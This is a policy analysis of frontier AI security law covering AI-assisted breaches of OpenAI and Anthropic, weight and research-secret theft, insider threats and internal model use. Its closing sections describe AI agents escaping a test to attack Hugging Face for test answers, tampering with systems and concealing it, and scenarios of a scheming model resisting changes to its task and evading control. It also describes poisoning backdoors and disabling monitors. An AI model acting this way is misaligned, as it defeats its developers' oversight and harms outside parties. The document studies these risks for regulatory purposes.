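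In September 2026, researchers from Hacktron, a small security firm in India, broke into OpenAI with the help of an Anthropic model. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* presented the breach as a sign of how vulnerable frontier companies are. The researchers combined a flaw in a forum with a weakness in OpenAI's single sign-on, a service that lets one login open many systems. *Claude Opus 5 Helped Researchers Breach OpenAI in 72 Hours* (Jungco, 2026) reported that they reached internal systems in under 72 hours. *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI's GitHub repository using Claude* (Deutscher, 2026) reported that they also got into a repository on GitHub, a service where companies store code. The breach shows the problem with a shared login, which can let attackers reach other systems through a forum that holds no model weights itself.

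Three people working for three days are much closer to RAND's second kind of attacker than to its third. OpenAI's weights could still be protected above SL2, because a company may guard its weights far better than its code. But the comparison suggests that RAND's scale is becoming outdated. The levels measure an attack in people, months and dollars, and a capable model can now do work that would once have needed a larger team. A system built to stop ten professionals in 2024 may therefore fail against a team of the same size that uses good AI agents.

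### The Cathedral intrusion

A month later, a break-in at Anthropic drew more attention in Washington. Cathedral, a security startup founded by former members of the Department of Government Efficiency, told Anthropic in October that its AI agents had found ways into the company's internal systems. *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) summarized the findings from a draft report seen by the Washington Post. The agents took less than 12 hours to get in, exploiting flaws in business software from outside vendors. They reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages. Some of the messages discussed advanced AI models, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统*, 2026).

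Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of its sales, human resources and IT systems, which held business contact details and some basic user account records. It said the researchers did not reach weights, source code or customers' conversations with its models. They had first tried for several days to break Anthropic's own software and failed. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day. Anthropic found no sign that anyone else had used the flaws. It informed federal officials and disabled the affected software until the vendors confirmed they had fixed it.

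Cathedral had been working under Anthropic's bug bounty program, which pays outsiders to find flaws. Anthropic accused it of breaking the program's rules by not disclosing everything it had done, and of exaggerating the implications for national security. Cathedral replied that it had followed good research practice and accessed as little data as possible. Its draft report described a serious mismatch between new attack methods and the defenses around some of the country's most sensitive technology.

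Both sides have a stake in how serious the breach looks. Cathedral sells AI security tools to companies and the US government, and a Trump administration official said that three federal agencies had recently hired it. Anthropic would like the breach to look small. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the draft at the Post's request. He thought that Cathedral had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its outside vendors better, but said that almost every company struggles with this.

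The two accounts differ more about what the intrusion means than about what happened. As Anthropic points out, the first attempt failed, which is fair evidence that its own software was harder to break into than its vendors'. But attackers can choose their route, and these quickly found another. Business records are also useful for a second attack because they can show who works with the weights, how colleagues write to one another and who might be tempted by money. They can also reveal research secrets.

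### Whether anyone had to report it

California's law was the only one of the three state laws in force in October, and it did not require a report. Under *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), unauthorized access to weights is a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". Cathedral's agents hurt nobody and, on Anthropic's account, did not reach any weights. The other kinds of incident also require actual harm, except for a model's deception of its own developer, and nothing in the published accounts suggests such deception. New York's and Illinois's laws would not have required a report either, had they been in force.

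The EU Code is harder to apply. A signatory must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved. The Code counts "(self-)exfiltration of model weights" as such a breach, and its glossary extends this to any unauthorized person who accesses or transfers the weights "or associated assets" from secure storage. Salary records are very unlikely to count as associated assets. The rule also covers cyberattacks, but only if "the involvement of their model (directly or indirectly)" led to the breach. If Cathedral's agents had run on one of Anthropic's models, Anthropic might have had to report the attack on itself.

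Oddly, the same wording, read literally, might have required Anthropic to report the OpenAI break-in if the breach was serious enough, because an Anthropic model helped the attackers. OpenAI would have had to report it only if the repository held assets associated with a model. The drafters were evidently thinking about what a model does or what someone does to it, and a break-in at a company's offices fits neither well.

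The Code has a slower reporting route for near misses, which it defines as situations in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. If a near miss undermines a signatory's case that its risks are acceptable, the signatory has a reason to update the report it gives the EU's AI Office on the model. The AI Office must receive the updated version within five business days of its approval. A company that regarded the Cathedral intrusion as a near miss could therefore end up telling the AI Office about it, but the company would make that judgment itself.

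When Anthropic informed federal officials, then, AI law probably did not require it to do so. Data-breach laws may apply to the account records, and securities law may matter for some companies, but neither is designed to ensure that a regulator learns how close an intruder came to a model.

### Theft as an incident under the state laws

The injury requirement also delays reports of thefts that do lead to disaster. Suppose intruders copy a company's weights in April 2027. In November they use the copy to attack a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. On November 20, the company discovers that the attackers used its model. The theft becomes reportable only then, about seven months after it happened. California allows 15 days from discovery, so the report is due by December 5. New York allows 72 hours from when the company determines that an incident occurred, or has facts supporting a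 reasonable belief that one did, so that report is due by November 23.

A developer may never learn that a stolen copy of its model was involved in an incident, because the copy runs on the thieves' machines, where the developer can't see what it does.

SB 53 also has a 24-hour reporting rule for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but it applies only to critical safety incidents. A theft of weights qualifies only after it has hurt someone, so the rule can prompt a quick warning about further injuries but not about the first.

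New York's law has the same injury requirement, but the state has more room to fix this without a new statute. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, the new oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services can issue regulations, potentially including additional reporting requirements. It is uncertain whether the office could require reports of thefts that the legislature left out of the definition, and a company would probably challenge such a rule. SB 53's section on incidents gives California's Office of Emergency Services a much smaller power, to accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal rule in place of its own.

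### What the states require on security

SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to describe how the company protects "unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer" by insiders or outsiders.

The statute leaves open whether "unreleased" weights are those of a model the company has not launched or weights it has not given out. The difference is large because most leading models are available to the public while their weights stay on the company's servers. The second meaning fits the text better, since the text refers to unreleased weights, not unreleased models. It also fits the statute's purpose better, because launching a model doesn't make its weights less worth stealing.

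"Modification or transfer" covers tampering as well as theft. It doesn't obviously cover an intruder who secretly runs a model on the company's servers, since the intruder neither changes nor moves the weights. Because the phrase is about weights, a company can comply without mentioning its sales software, forum or chat service, unless it regards them as routes to the weights, as a careful company would after the break-ins at OpenAI and Anthropic.

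The public may not learn much from the description. SB 53 allows a company to redact whatever it must to protect its cybersecurity or trade secrets, among other things, and it will have the best reasons to do so in the security chapter. It has to describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years, but it does not have to send that text to the state. Allowing these redactions is reasonable, since publishing the exact limits on outgoing traffic would help a thief plan around them. But it means that outsiders often cannot tell a strong security program from a weak one.

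The quarterly reports to the state do not fill this gap, because they summarize assessments of catastrophic risk from a company's internal use of its models, and theft of a stored copy is not internal use. The definition of catastrophic risk includes "storage", so the framework as a whole has to address theft, but the rule on quarterly summaries does not mention storage.

The state can still enforce the duty, but the attorney general would first have to find out about the theft. If a company's framework requires two people to approve any access to weights, and an investigation after a theft finds that one person could get access alone, the company has broken the law even though it did not have to report the theft. In New York, the penalty for departing from a framework is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

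### What the EU Code requires on security

Signatories to the EU Code commit to adequately protecting their models and the physical infrastructure around them. They choose a "Security Goal" that names the attackers their defenses should stop. These must include at least insiders and a type of outside attacker, which the glossary defines as about ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and no existing access to the company. This outside attacker almost exactly matches RAND's third kind, so the minimum is roughly SL3.

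The Code refers to "other expected threat actors" without naming state hacking agencies, and it tells companies to consider the current and expected capabilities of their models. A company whose model can break into classified systems would have trouble arguing that it doesn't expect foreign governments to be interested in the model.

An appendix turns the goal into objectives, each with a measure for achieving it. Leaving aside those on insiders, the objectives fall into four groups:

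| Part of the appendix | What it aims to prevent or ensure | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1, general security | Network intrusion, phishing, malware and exploited flaws | Multi-factor login, email filtering, rules on portable drives, regular software updates |
| 4.2, stored and running weights | Untracked copies, and unauthorized copying or access | A register of every device that holds weights, alerts when someone copies them to an unmanaged device, encryption, restricted data centers |
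| 4.3, software that can reach weights | Unnecessary access and gradual leakage | Approval for each person and program, checked at least every six months; security reviews of code; limits on output |
| 4.5, assurance | Evidence that the defenses work | Outside reviews, simulated attacks, bug bounties, intrusion detection on all networks and devices |

Several of these measures deal directly with the problems described above. The register makes a company find its forgotten copies, and output limits slow a theft down. The general measures apply to shared systems that nobody would think of as part of a model. Cathedral came to test Anthropic through bug bounties. However, none of the listed measures specifically covers managing outside vendors, and Cathedral got in through vendors' software.

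A signatory may replace any listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, and it may introduce protections in stages as a model becomes more capable. Some measures apply only "as appropriate", including confidential computing, which uses special hardware to protect weights even while a machine is using them. This flexibility makes sense because companies' systems differ, but it leaves room for argument about whether a substitute is good enough. The signatory must, however, explain its security and justify any substitutes to the regulator, the AI Office, before the model goes on the European market.

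The Code exempts a model from these commitments if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. The reasoning is sound, since a thief gains little by stealing a model worse than one available for free. But the Code doesn't specify how to compare two models when one is weaker overall but stronger in a dangerous field such as virology. Companies should also be careful about relying on the exemption where models share systems, because relaxing security on an exempt model's server also weakens the protection of the company's best model if the same accounts can open both servers.

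The Code is voluntary. CSET (2025), a research center at Georgetown University, reported that Meta had refused to sign, while OpenAI, Google, Mistral AI and Anthropic had expressed support. Providers that don't sign must still comply with the AI Act, which requires them to give models with systemic risk cybersecurity and physical protection and to report serious incidents, but describes these duties only in general terms. CSET expects the Code to indicate how much rigor regulators will look for from companies that choose their own methods.

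### How far each law reaches

| Law | Security of weights | Theft of weights that injures nobody | Intrusion that stops short of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Describe and follow | Nothing | Nothing |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | Describe in detail and follow | Nothing, unless regulations add a duty | Nothing, unless regulations add a duty |
| SB 315 | Describe and follow, from 2028 | Nothing | Nothing |
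| EU Code | Meet a standard, with some choice of methods | Report within five days | Usually no report; a near miss may lead to an updated model report |
| EU AI Act, for companies outside the Code | Meet a general standard | Report if it is a serious incident | Unclear |

The states could close the gap in the third column without changing the 10^26 threshold. If California deleted the words "that results in death or bodily injury" from its first kind of incident, the April theft would be reportable within 15 days. The definition also covers unauthorized access, so an employee opening the wrong folder would be reportable too, and lawmakers would want some filter. SB 1047 had one. It counted a theft only if the theft demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm.

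The last column needs a different change. Cathedral's agents did not reach any model weights, so a definition based on weights would not cover what they did. To require reports of such intrusions, a legislature would have to extend the duty to the company's own systems and decide how close to a model an intruder must come before the company has to notify the state.

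## Insiders and the theft of research secrets

An insider threat is theft, sabotage or leakage by a person or AI system with legitimate access. Unlike the researchers who broke into OpenAI and Anthropic, a company's employees and contractors already have access, and so do the AI agents that work on its systems.

### What an insider can do

An engineer on the training cluster who wants to copy the weights doesn't have to break in, which is the hardest step for an outsider, but still has to move an enormous file without anyone noticing. Traffic limits, encryption and a register of copies therefore help against insiders as well as outsiders.

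Thieves can also target research secrets, which are unpublished methods, such as training techniques or architectures, that improve models or make them cheaper to train. A secret can be as simple as knowing that an idea every laboratory has considered works at large scale.

An insider who can edit the training data can sabotage a model without stealing anything, by planting a backdoor (a hidden behavior that a chosen phrase sets off). *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that about 250 malicious documents were enough to backdoor models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the backdoor only made the models produce gibberish. An outsider has to put such documents on the web and hope that the company collects them, whereas an employee can add them directly.

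Sabotaging a safety system may take even less, perhaps only a change to one setting that stops a monitor from raising alerts. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine an insider secretly taking over the process a developer uses to detect worrying behavior in its models. The developer would keep testing its models and could keep getting reassuring results.

Insiders also leak secrets by accident. In 2023, Samsung engineers pasted confidential source code into ChatGPT to get help with it, which sent the code to another company's servers. Background checks would not have prevented this, because the engineers meant no harm.

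### Why methods are harder to guard than weights

A company's full documentation of its training methods would take up 6 megabytes if it ran to 2,000 pages at 3 kilobytes each. A cap on outgoing traffic that made a terabyte of model weights take nine days to transfer would let these documents out in about five seconds. The best ideas may fit on one notebook page or in someone's memory, and network monitoring cannot detect them there.

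It is also harder to limit access to research secrets than to model weights. Thousands of employees can use a model through an interface without access to the file that holds its weights. But the people who improve a training method have to understand it, and so do many of those who run it, fix it when it fails or design chips and software around it.

California generally refuses to enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor, so a researcher can move directly from one laboratory to another. The researcher may lawfully take along general skill and experience but not the old employer's secrets, and the two can be hard to tell apart. The old employer can sue under trade-secret law, but usually only once it suspects wrongdoing.

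A company may never suspect that its research secrets were stolen, because copying a document leaves the original in place and a rival's finished model rarely reveals how the rival trained it. The company also cannot replace a stolen method as it would a stolen password.

Stolen weights have the advantage of working immediately. A stolen method is useful only to someone with chips, data and capable engineers, so the likely buyers are rival developers and governments. But a method may be worth more to them than weights in the long run, because it can improve every model they train afterward.

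### What a stolen method is worth

Consider a method that cuts the compute needed for a given level of performance to a quarter. A thief who has it can match a run of 10^26 operations with

10^26 ÷ 4 = 2.5 × 10^25 operations.

If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, 20,000 chips take about 145 days to complete a run of 10^26 operations. With the stolen method, the same chips take about 36 days, or 5,000 chips take about 145 days. A government or company that cannot buy 20,000 advanced chips may well be able to get 5,000.

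The thief's model also falls below the American threshold. In general, a method that cuts compute by a factor of *k* lets a thief match a run of size *C* with *C*/*k* operations, and the thief avoids the state laws if *C*/*k* is no more than 10^26. A fourfold saving is therefore enough to match a run of 3 × 10^26 operations and avoid those laws, but a run of 5 × 10^26 would take a fivefold saving. The EU's presumption begins at 10^25, so a thief would need a tenfold saving to match even a 10^26 run without triggering it. For a foreign thief who never sells in America or Europe, the thresholds hardly matter, and the only benefit is needing fewer chips.

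A leading company's methods could plausibly, together, cut the compute it needs fourfold. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, studied models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a fourfold saving takes about 16 months of progress, or between 10 and 28 months across their range of uncertainty. A thief who stole the complete training recipe of a company 16 months ahead would gain about a fourfold saving, while one who stole a single technique would usually gain less.

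But the gains are very uneven. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested important innovations from the same period in small experiments and could account for less than a tenfold gain in total. Most of the progress they could explain came from a few changes whose benefits grow with the amount of compute, above all the switch to the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. By this account, only a few secrets are worth much, and those are worth most to a thief with plenty of chips. It also means a company may not know which of its secrets are valuable until it tries them at scale.

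Both studies measure published methods, since outsiders can't measure the methods a company keeps secret. Google published the transformer in 2017, and the whole field used it. Stolen secrets also lose their value as others find the same ideas. If the rest of the field keeps halving the compute it needs for a given result every eight months, a fourfold advantage lasts about 16 months.

### Three cases

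Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material from Google's network to a personal cloud account, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Prosecutors said he pasted material into the notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes into PDFs and uploaded those. Meanwhile, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese startup and then founded another, telling potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. He downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned.

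The files described Google's custom AI chips, its network cards and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. Such secrets make each operation faster or cheaper but do not reduce the number of operations a model needs. They would not help a thief keep a model's training below a compute threshold, though they might help the thief afford to train a model above it.

In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported that Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions in August because he found too little evidence that Ding intended to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would. The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins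 Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

Each remaining count carried up to ten years in prison. Ding was sentenced to one year minus a day, followed by two years of supervised release, and was ordered to pay a $2,500 fine and nearly $190,000 in restitution, as Miller reported in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). He is appealing the conviction, and the State Department has sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reported in October that the sanctions covered five Chinese companies and that Beijing had protested them.

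The theft went on for about a year at one of the world's most technically capable companies, so even if it was feeble, that is not very reassuring. A background check at hiring probably would not have stopped it, because Ding began taking files three years after he joined, when the startup was courting him.

The second case is a dispute between American rivals. In August 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer, alleging that he had copied confidential material about its chatbot, Grok, before leaving for a job at OpenAI. A federal judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI. Even if xAI's allegations were true, the public danger would be smaller than if a foreign government had the same files, because OpenAI already builds frontier models and is subject to the same state laws as xAI. Much theft of research secrets mainly harms the company that loses them,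 so there is less reason for a law on catastrophic risk to cover it.

In the most recent case, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder on September 30, 2026, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. Kanchwala's *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device* (2026) reported that the room regularly hosted discussions of unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments. The FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer on October 9. The criminal complaint alleges that cameras recorded him about half a dozen times in September near the room, which he had no authority to use, and that a newly installed camera later showed him checking behind the television. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) also carried a statement from OpenAI, which had fired him, saying it had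 no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data.

The engineer has pleaded not guilty to one count of secretly recording conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. His trial begins on January 20, 2027, according to Constantin's *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (2026). Prosecutors say he was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, but they have not charged him with espionage. In a motion for his release, the defense said prosecutors had acknowledged finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or acting as a Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that the defense had no basis for assuming the investigation was over, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获准100万美元保释，将戴电子脚镣居家候审* (2026). The judge ordered his release on a $1 million bond and said, "There is no spy story that we are talking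 about right now", according to AFP's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026).

It is therefore too early to count this as a theft of research secrets. But regardless of who planted it, the recorder could have picked up research plans without any access to the company's computers, and even perfect protection of the weights would not have prevented that.

### What the EU Code requires on insiders

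The EU Code devotes Appendix 4.4 to insiders and also addresses them in parts of the surrounding appendices. Signatories commit to background checks on employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably obtain, access to unreleased weights or to the systems that control that access. They also commit to training staff to recognize and report insider threats, and to checking training data for signs of tampering. Another measure limits how many people can reach the weights through less protected interfaces.

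Appendix 4.5 adds "periodic personnel integrity testing" to find out whether the other insider measures work. The Code does not define the term, but a company might, for example, send an employee a fake offer of money for information and see whether the employee reports it. While the background checks are aimed at people who take a job to get access, recurring tests may also catch people who change after they are hired, as Ding apparently did.

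Models count as possible insiders too. The appendix covers "(self-)exfiltration or sabotage carried out by models", and calls for sandboxes, isolated environments that limit what a model can reach when it runs code. As companies hand more of their engineering to AI agents, these measures may become the most important part of the appendix. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a developer might use a misaligned model to watch for insider threats, in which case the monitor would itself be a possible insider threat.

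The Code's personnel measures depend on access to model weights, but knowledge of training methods is spread quite differently among staff. Suppose that at a company with 4,000 staff, 150 can access the weights, another 50 run the systems that control access, and 600 know how the company trains its models. The Code clearly requires checks on the first two groups, but it requires checks on the 600 only if they also have, or might reasonably get, access to the weights.

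The same limit applies to physical security. Samwald and colleagues include regular inspections of data centers and "other sensitive working environments" for unauthorized people or devices. Such an inspection might well find a recorder behind a television in an executive conference room. But the stated objective is to protect systems that host model weights, so a signatory could reasonably leave that room out.

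### Whether any law protects research secrets

SB 53, like the laws modeled on it, mentions insiders only in its cybersecurity item, which is limited to unreleased model weights. That item does not mention background checks, staff training or safeguards against data tampering, although a company may promise any of these in its framework.

SB 53 mentions trade secrets only in connection with information that companies publish or give to the state. It lets companies redact them, and it requires officials to "strongly consider" risks to them before passing on incident reports and to keep them out of the state's annual summaries. The act does not require companies to protect their own trade secrets from theft.

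One odd exception is autonomous theft by a frontier model, which can count as a catastrophic risk if it causes a loss of over $1 billion in property. California's text defines property as "tangible or intangible", and a research secret is intangible property. The framework would therefore arguably have to address the risk of an AI agent autonomously stealing a secret worth $2 billion, although the definition would not cover an engineer who stole the same secret. A company could still argue that copying a secret does not cause its "loss", since the owner still has it.

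The laws' compute threshold widens the gap. A model that a thief trains with 2.5 × 10^25 operations is too small to be a frontier model under the state laws, so even if it helped someone kill hundreds of people, the developer whose secrets were stolen would not have to address that kind of harm in its framework.

EU rules come a little closer to covering research secrets. General measures in the Code, such as multi-factor login and intrusion detection, protect research documents on the same networks as the model, but the security appendix does not list training methods among the things to protect. Elsewhere, the Code includes algorithmic efficiency among the trends that companies might forecast when they assess risk. The AI Act goes further in recital 115, part of its preamble, which suggests securing "model weights, algorithms, servers, and data sets" and also mentions accidental leaks.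 A recital can guide a court or regulator in reading the Act, but it does not create a duty by itself. The binding text requires protection for the model and its physical infrastructure, which does not cover an unpublished method that the company has not yet used.

Lawmakers could close the gap without listing dangerous algorithms in the law, which Ball and Ramakrishnan worry might reveal them. A statute could require each company to identify the unpublished methods whose theft would do the most damage, and to describe in general terms how it protects them. The list could stay inside the company, available to an auditor or inspector. The framework would then cover research secrets without legislators having to know any of them, but each company would still decide how strict its protections should be.

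### The case against strict vetting

Many more people at an AI company know its research methods than can access its model weights, so protecting the methods by vetting staff means vetting a large part of the company. Checks as thorough as those for a government security clearance can take months, and a researcher with several job offers may not wait.

Most people flagged by a broad screen will be innocent. Suppose that five of a company's 5,000 employees would steal secrets, and that a screen flags 80 percent of thieves and 5 percent of everyone else. It would flag four of the five thieves and about 250 honest employees, so more than 98 percent of those flagged would be innocent. A stricter screen might catch the fifth thief, but it would also flag more innocent people.

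Ding and the OpenAI engineer are both foreign nationals, so suspicion is likely to fall more heavily on foreign employees, and a nervous company might decide to hire fewer of them. The *Global AI Talent Tracker*, from the think tank MacroPolo, found that researchers with first degrees from China made up 38 percent of top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022, slightly more than those with American first degrees. Treating all these Chinese-educated researchers as suspects would be unjust and could weaken the companies that vetting is supposed to protect. American law generally prohibits employers from rejecting applicants because of their national origin.

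The US Justice Department started its China Initiative in 2018 to combat economic espionage, and ended it in 2022 after several cases against academics had collapsed and critics had accused it of bias. In *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), Xie, Lin and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, and 72 percent said they did not feel safe as academic researchers. Suspicion of insiders can also help a rival country. American officials took away the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen's security clearance in 1950 and deported him in 1955, and he went on to lead China's missile program. Yet vetting can miss real spies, as it did when British officials cleared the physicist Klaus Fuchs, who gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb.

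Secrecy within a company also has drawbacks. If each team knows only its own part of a training method, fewer people can notice a mistake in the whole method, and safety researchers may not learn about a change that affects their tests. Employees who expect fake bribes and constant monitoring may become reluctant to raise concerns or discuss their work with outside scientists.

All this is a weak argument against the Code's fairly narrow background checks, which concentrate on people with access to weights, but a better one against extending them to everyone who knows a secret. Controls on what people do, such as alerts when anyone uploads many internal documents to a personal account, apply to all staff equally. They would have been better suited to catching Ding, though they would not catch an engineer who remembers how the training run worked.

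### Insider acts under each law

An accidental leak of unreleased weights falls under the same rules as deliberate copying in all three states, because the framework covers any unauthorized transfer. Changing the weights without permission is also covered, but the states' cybersecurity item does not plainly extend to other sabotage, such as an employee poisoning training data or switching off a monitor. The company's own promises about governance and internal use may cover those acts.

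| Law | Copying weights | Taking a research secret | Sabotaging training or safety systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Describe and follow; report only after death or injury | Nothing, unless a frontier model is the thief | Describe and follow for changes to unreleased weights; otherwise depends on the company's framework |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | As in SB 53, but described in detail | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53, but described in detail |
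| SB 315 | As in SB 53, with the framework from 2028 | As in SB 53, from 2028 | As in SB 53, with the framework from 2028 |
| EU Code | Meet a standard that includes background checks; report within five days | No specific duty; general security measures help | Meet a standard that includes checks on training data |
| EU AI Act, for companies outside the Code | Meet a general standard; report if it is a serious incident | No express duty; a recital mentions algorithms | Meet a general standard; report if it is a serious incident |

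## Use of unreleased systems inside the company

An AI company usually uses a new model internally before selling it, and may never sell it. The AI agents that the EU Code counts among possible insiders are often unreleased models working on the company's own code, experiments and security.

### How internal use differs from release

OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it in 2023, according to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025), a primer from the safety organization Apollo Research. Such delays may have become shorter since then. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025, updated 2026), a legal commentary, cites an estimate that companies' best internal models were about two months ahead of the best public ones in February and March 2026.

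A company that sells access to a model normally trains it to refuse harmful requests, filters its answers and limits what it can do. Its own researchers may use a "helpful-only" version that complies with any request. Safeguards often make a model less useful, so staff have a reason to weaken them. A company also risks less damage to its reputation when only its employees use a model.

An internal model can have far more access than a customer's chatbot. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, mention models that read a company's private code, write to parts of it, start training runs and call on other AI systems. Some employees can also rewrite a model's standing instructions, and could make the model serve their own purposes. Stix and colleagues add that a model might be able to change the systems that oversee it, or the training of its successor. They acknowledge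 that outsiders have very little evidence about how much access companies grant.

Companies release models in numbered versions because customers expect a product to keep working the same way. Inside the company, engineers can retrain a model on new data every day, connect it to more tools and make variants that develop separately. When a public model misbehaves, customers complain, researchers investigate and journalists write about it, but usually only the company can notice when an internal model does.

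Internal use also has advantages for safety. There are fewer users, the company knows who they are and can withdraw the model at once, and terrorists and criminals can't simply open an account. Stix and colleagues praise OpenAI for keeping an early voice model inside the company while it studied the risks and designed safeguards.

### The scenarios in Apollo's primer

The primer concentrates on two dangers, losing control of a model and letting a few people use one to gain power unnoticed.

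The first scenario begins with a misaligned model, one whose goals differ from what its developers intended. The model schemes, meaning it pursues those goals covertly while appearing to cooperate. Suppose a company tells such a model to improve its AI research. The model cuts training costs to a third, so the company gives it more computing power and less supervision. Then ethics reviews, legal checks and disagreements among staff start to slow it down. If its training rewards results, the model may learn that it gets more done by collecting resources, working around people and resisting changes to its task. By the time anyone notices, the company may depend on it in too many places to take back control.

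Faster research would leave less time for checks. In the primer's illustration, algorithms that improve threefold a year start to improve ninefold, which fits a year of progress into six months because 9^0.5 = 3. (The primer calls this tripling the rate of progress, but 9 is 3 squared, so on its own exponential model the speed only doubles. Tripling it would mean a 27-fold improvement a year, and a year's progress in four months.)

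The other danger, which exists even if the model is aligned, is that an executive and a few trusted researchers might keep a much better model to themselves and use it for persuasion, hacking or strategy. Such work would once have needed many people, some of whom might have refused or told someone. If the model improved mainly through better software, outsiders would see no new data centers from which to infer the progress. Stix and colleagues think this could lead to a coup, or to governments gradually becoming dependent on a company that nobody elected.

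Both scenarios depend on uncertain assumptions. For the company to lose control, the model has to acquire the wrong goals, hide them from tests and staff, and have enough access to act on them. In April 2025, the only evidence in the primer was of incompetent scheming in controlled experiments. The power grab depends on a long lead over everyone else. A two-month lead would give conspirators little time unless progress became much faster.

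### What happened in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. KQED reported that OpenAI had told the models to hack as part of the test, but had not told them to leave the test environment or attack another company. Mission Local reported that about 700 agents joined the attack and that they were trying to steal the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing.

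On August 26, OpenAI and two independent research firms published technical reports on the Hugging Face attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026) listed other incidents, in which agents broke into OpenAI's own systems during internal tests, tampered with them and sometimes tried to conceal it. Other agents cheated on tasks unrelated to security. OpenAI admitted that early signs "could have triggered an earlier response", according to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*, and Anthropic and Meta later said that their own systems had gone rogue too.

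These cases make parts of the primer's first scenario look much less speculative. Unreleased models went outside the limits their developer had set, worked together and hid what they did, and the developer was slow to notice. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to pass a test, which falls far short of a lasting plan to take over the company. Mission Local's figures also suggest that about 500 of the roughly 1,200 agents that could have joined the attack did not.

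The public learns about most such incidents from the companies themselves. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 incidents from public sources. Of these, 21 came from reports that Anthropic published about its models and three from an OpenAI blog post. The list reflects how much each company discloses as well as how its models behave, so it does not show that Anthropic's models misbehave seven times as often as OpenAI's. OpenAI has said that the industry "does not yet have a clear standard" for reporting misaligned behavior in training, testing and use, according to CTech. In another case, OpenAI paused internal use of a model while it built new safeguards, and then told the public. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, approved of the pause and the disclosure but thought that people had become numb to such failures.

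*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that by November, many employees at both companies doubted that their best models could be released safely. The Axios article drew on more than two dozen sources, who said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models were difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. The companies were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

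The sources are anonymous and outsiders can't test the models, so it is hard to judge how serious the problems are. But neither company denied them in the replies Mills reported. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

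Keeping a model inside the company would protect the public from people who might misuse it, but the company's own staff would still be using a model they struggled to control. Withholding the model would also bring the primer's second scenario closer, because a few companies would have abilities that nobody else could buy. Under most of the laws described here, the company would owe the public less information about the model than if it had released it.

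### Why laws written for products miss internal use

Kwon and Casper trace this problem to product-safety law, which assumes that a company first develops a product and then sells it, and that most of the danger comes from customers using it. They find the same three gaps in the EU's rules, SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill in Congress.

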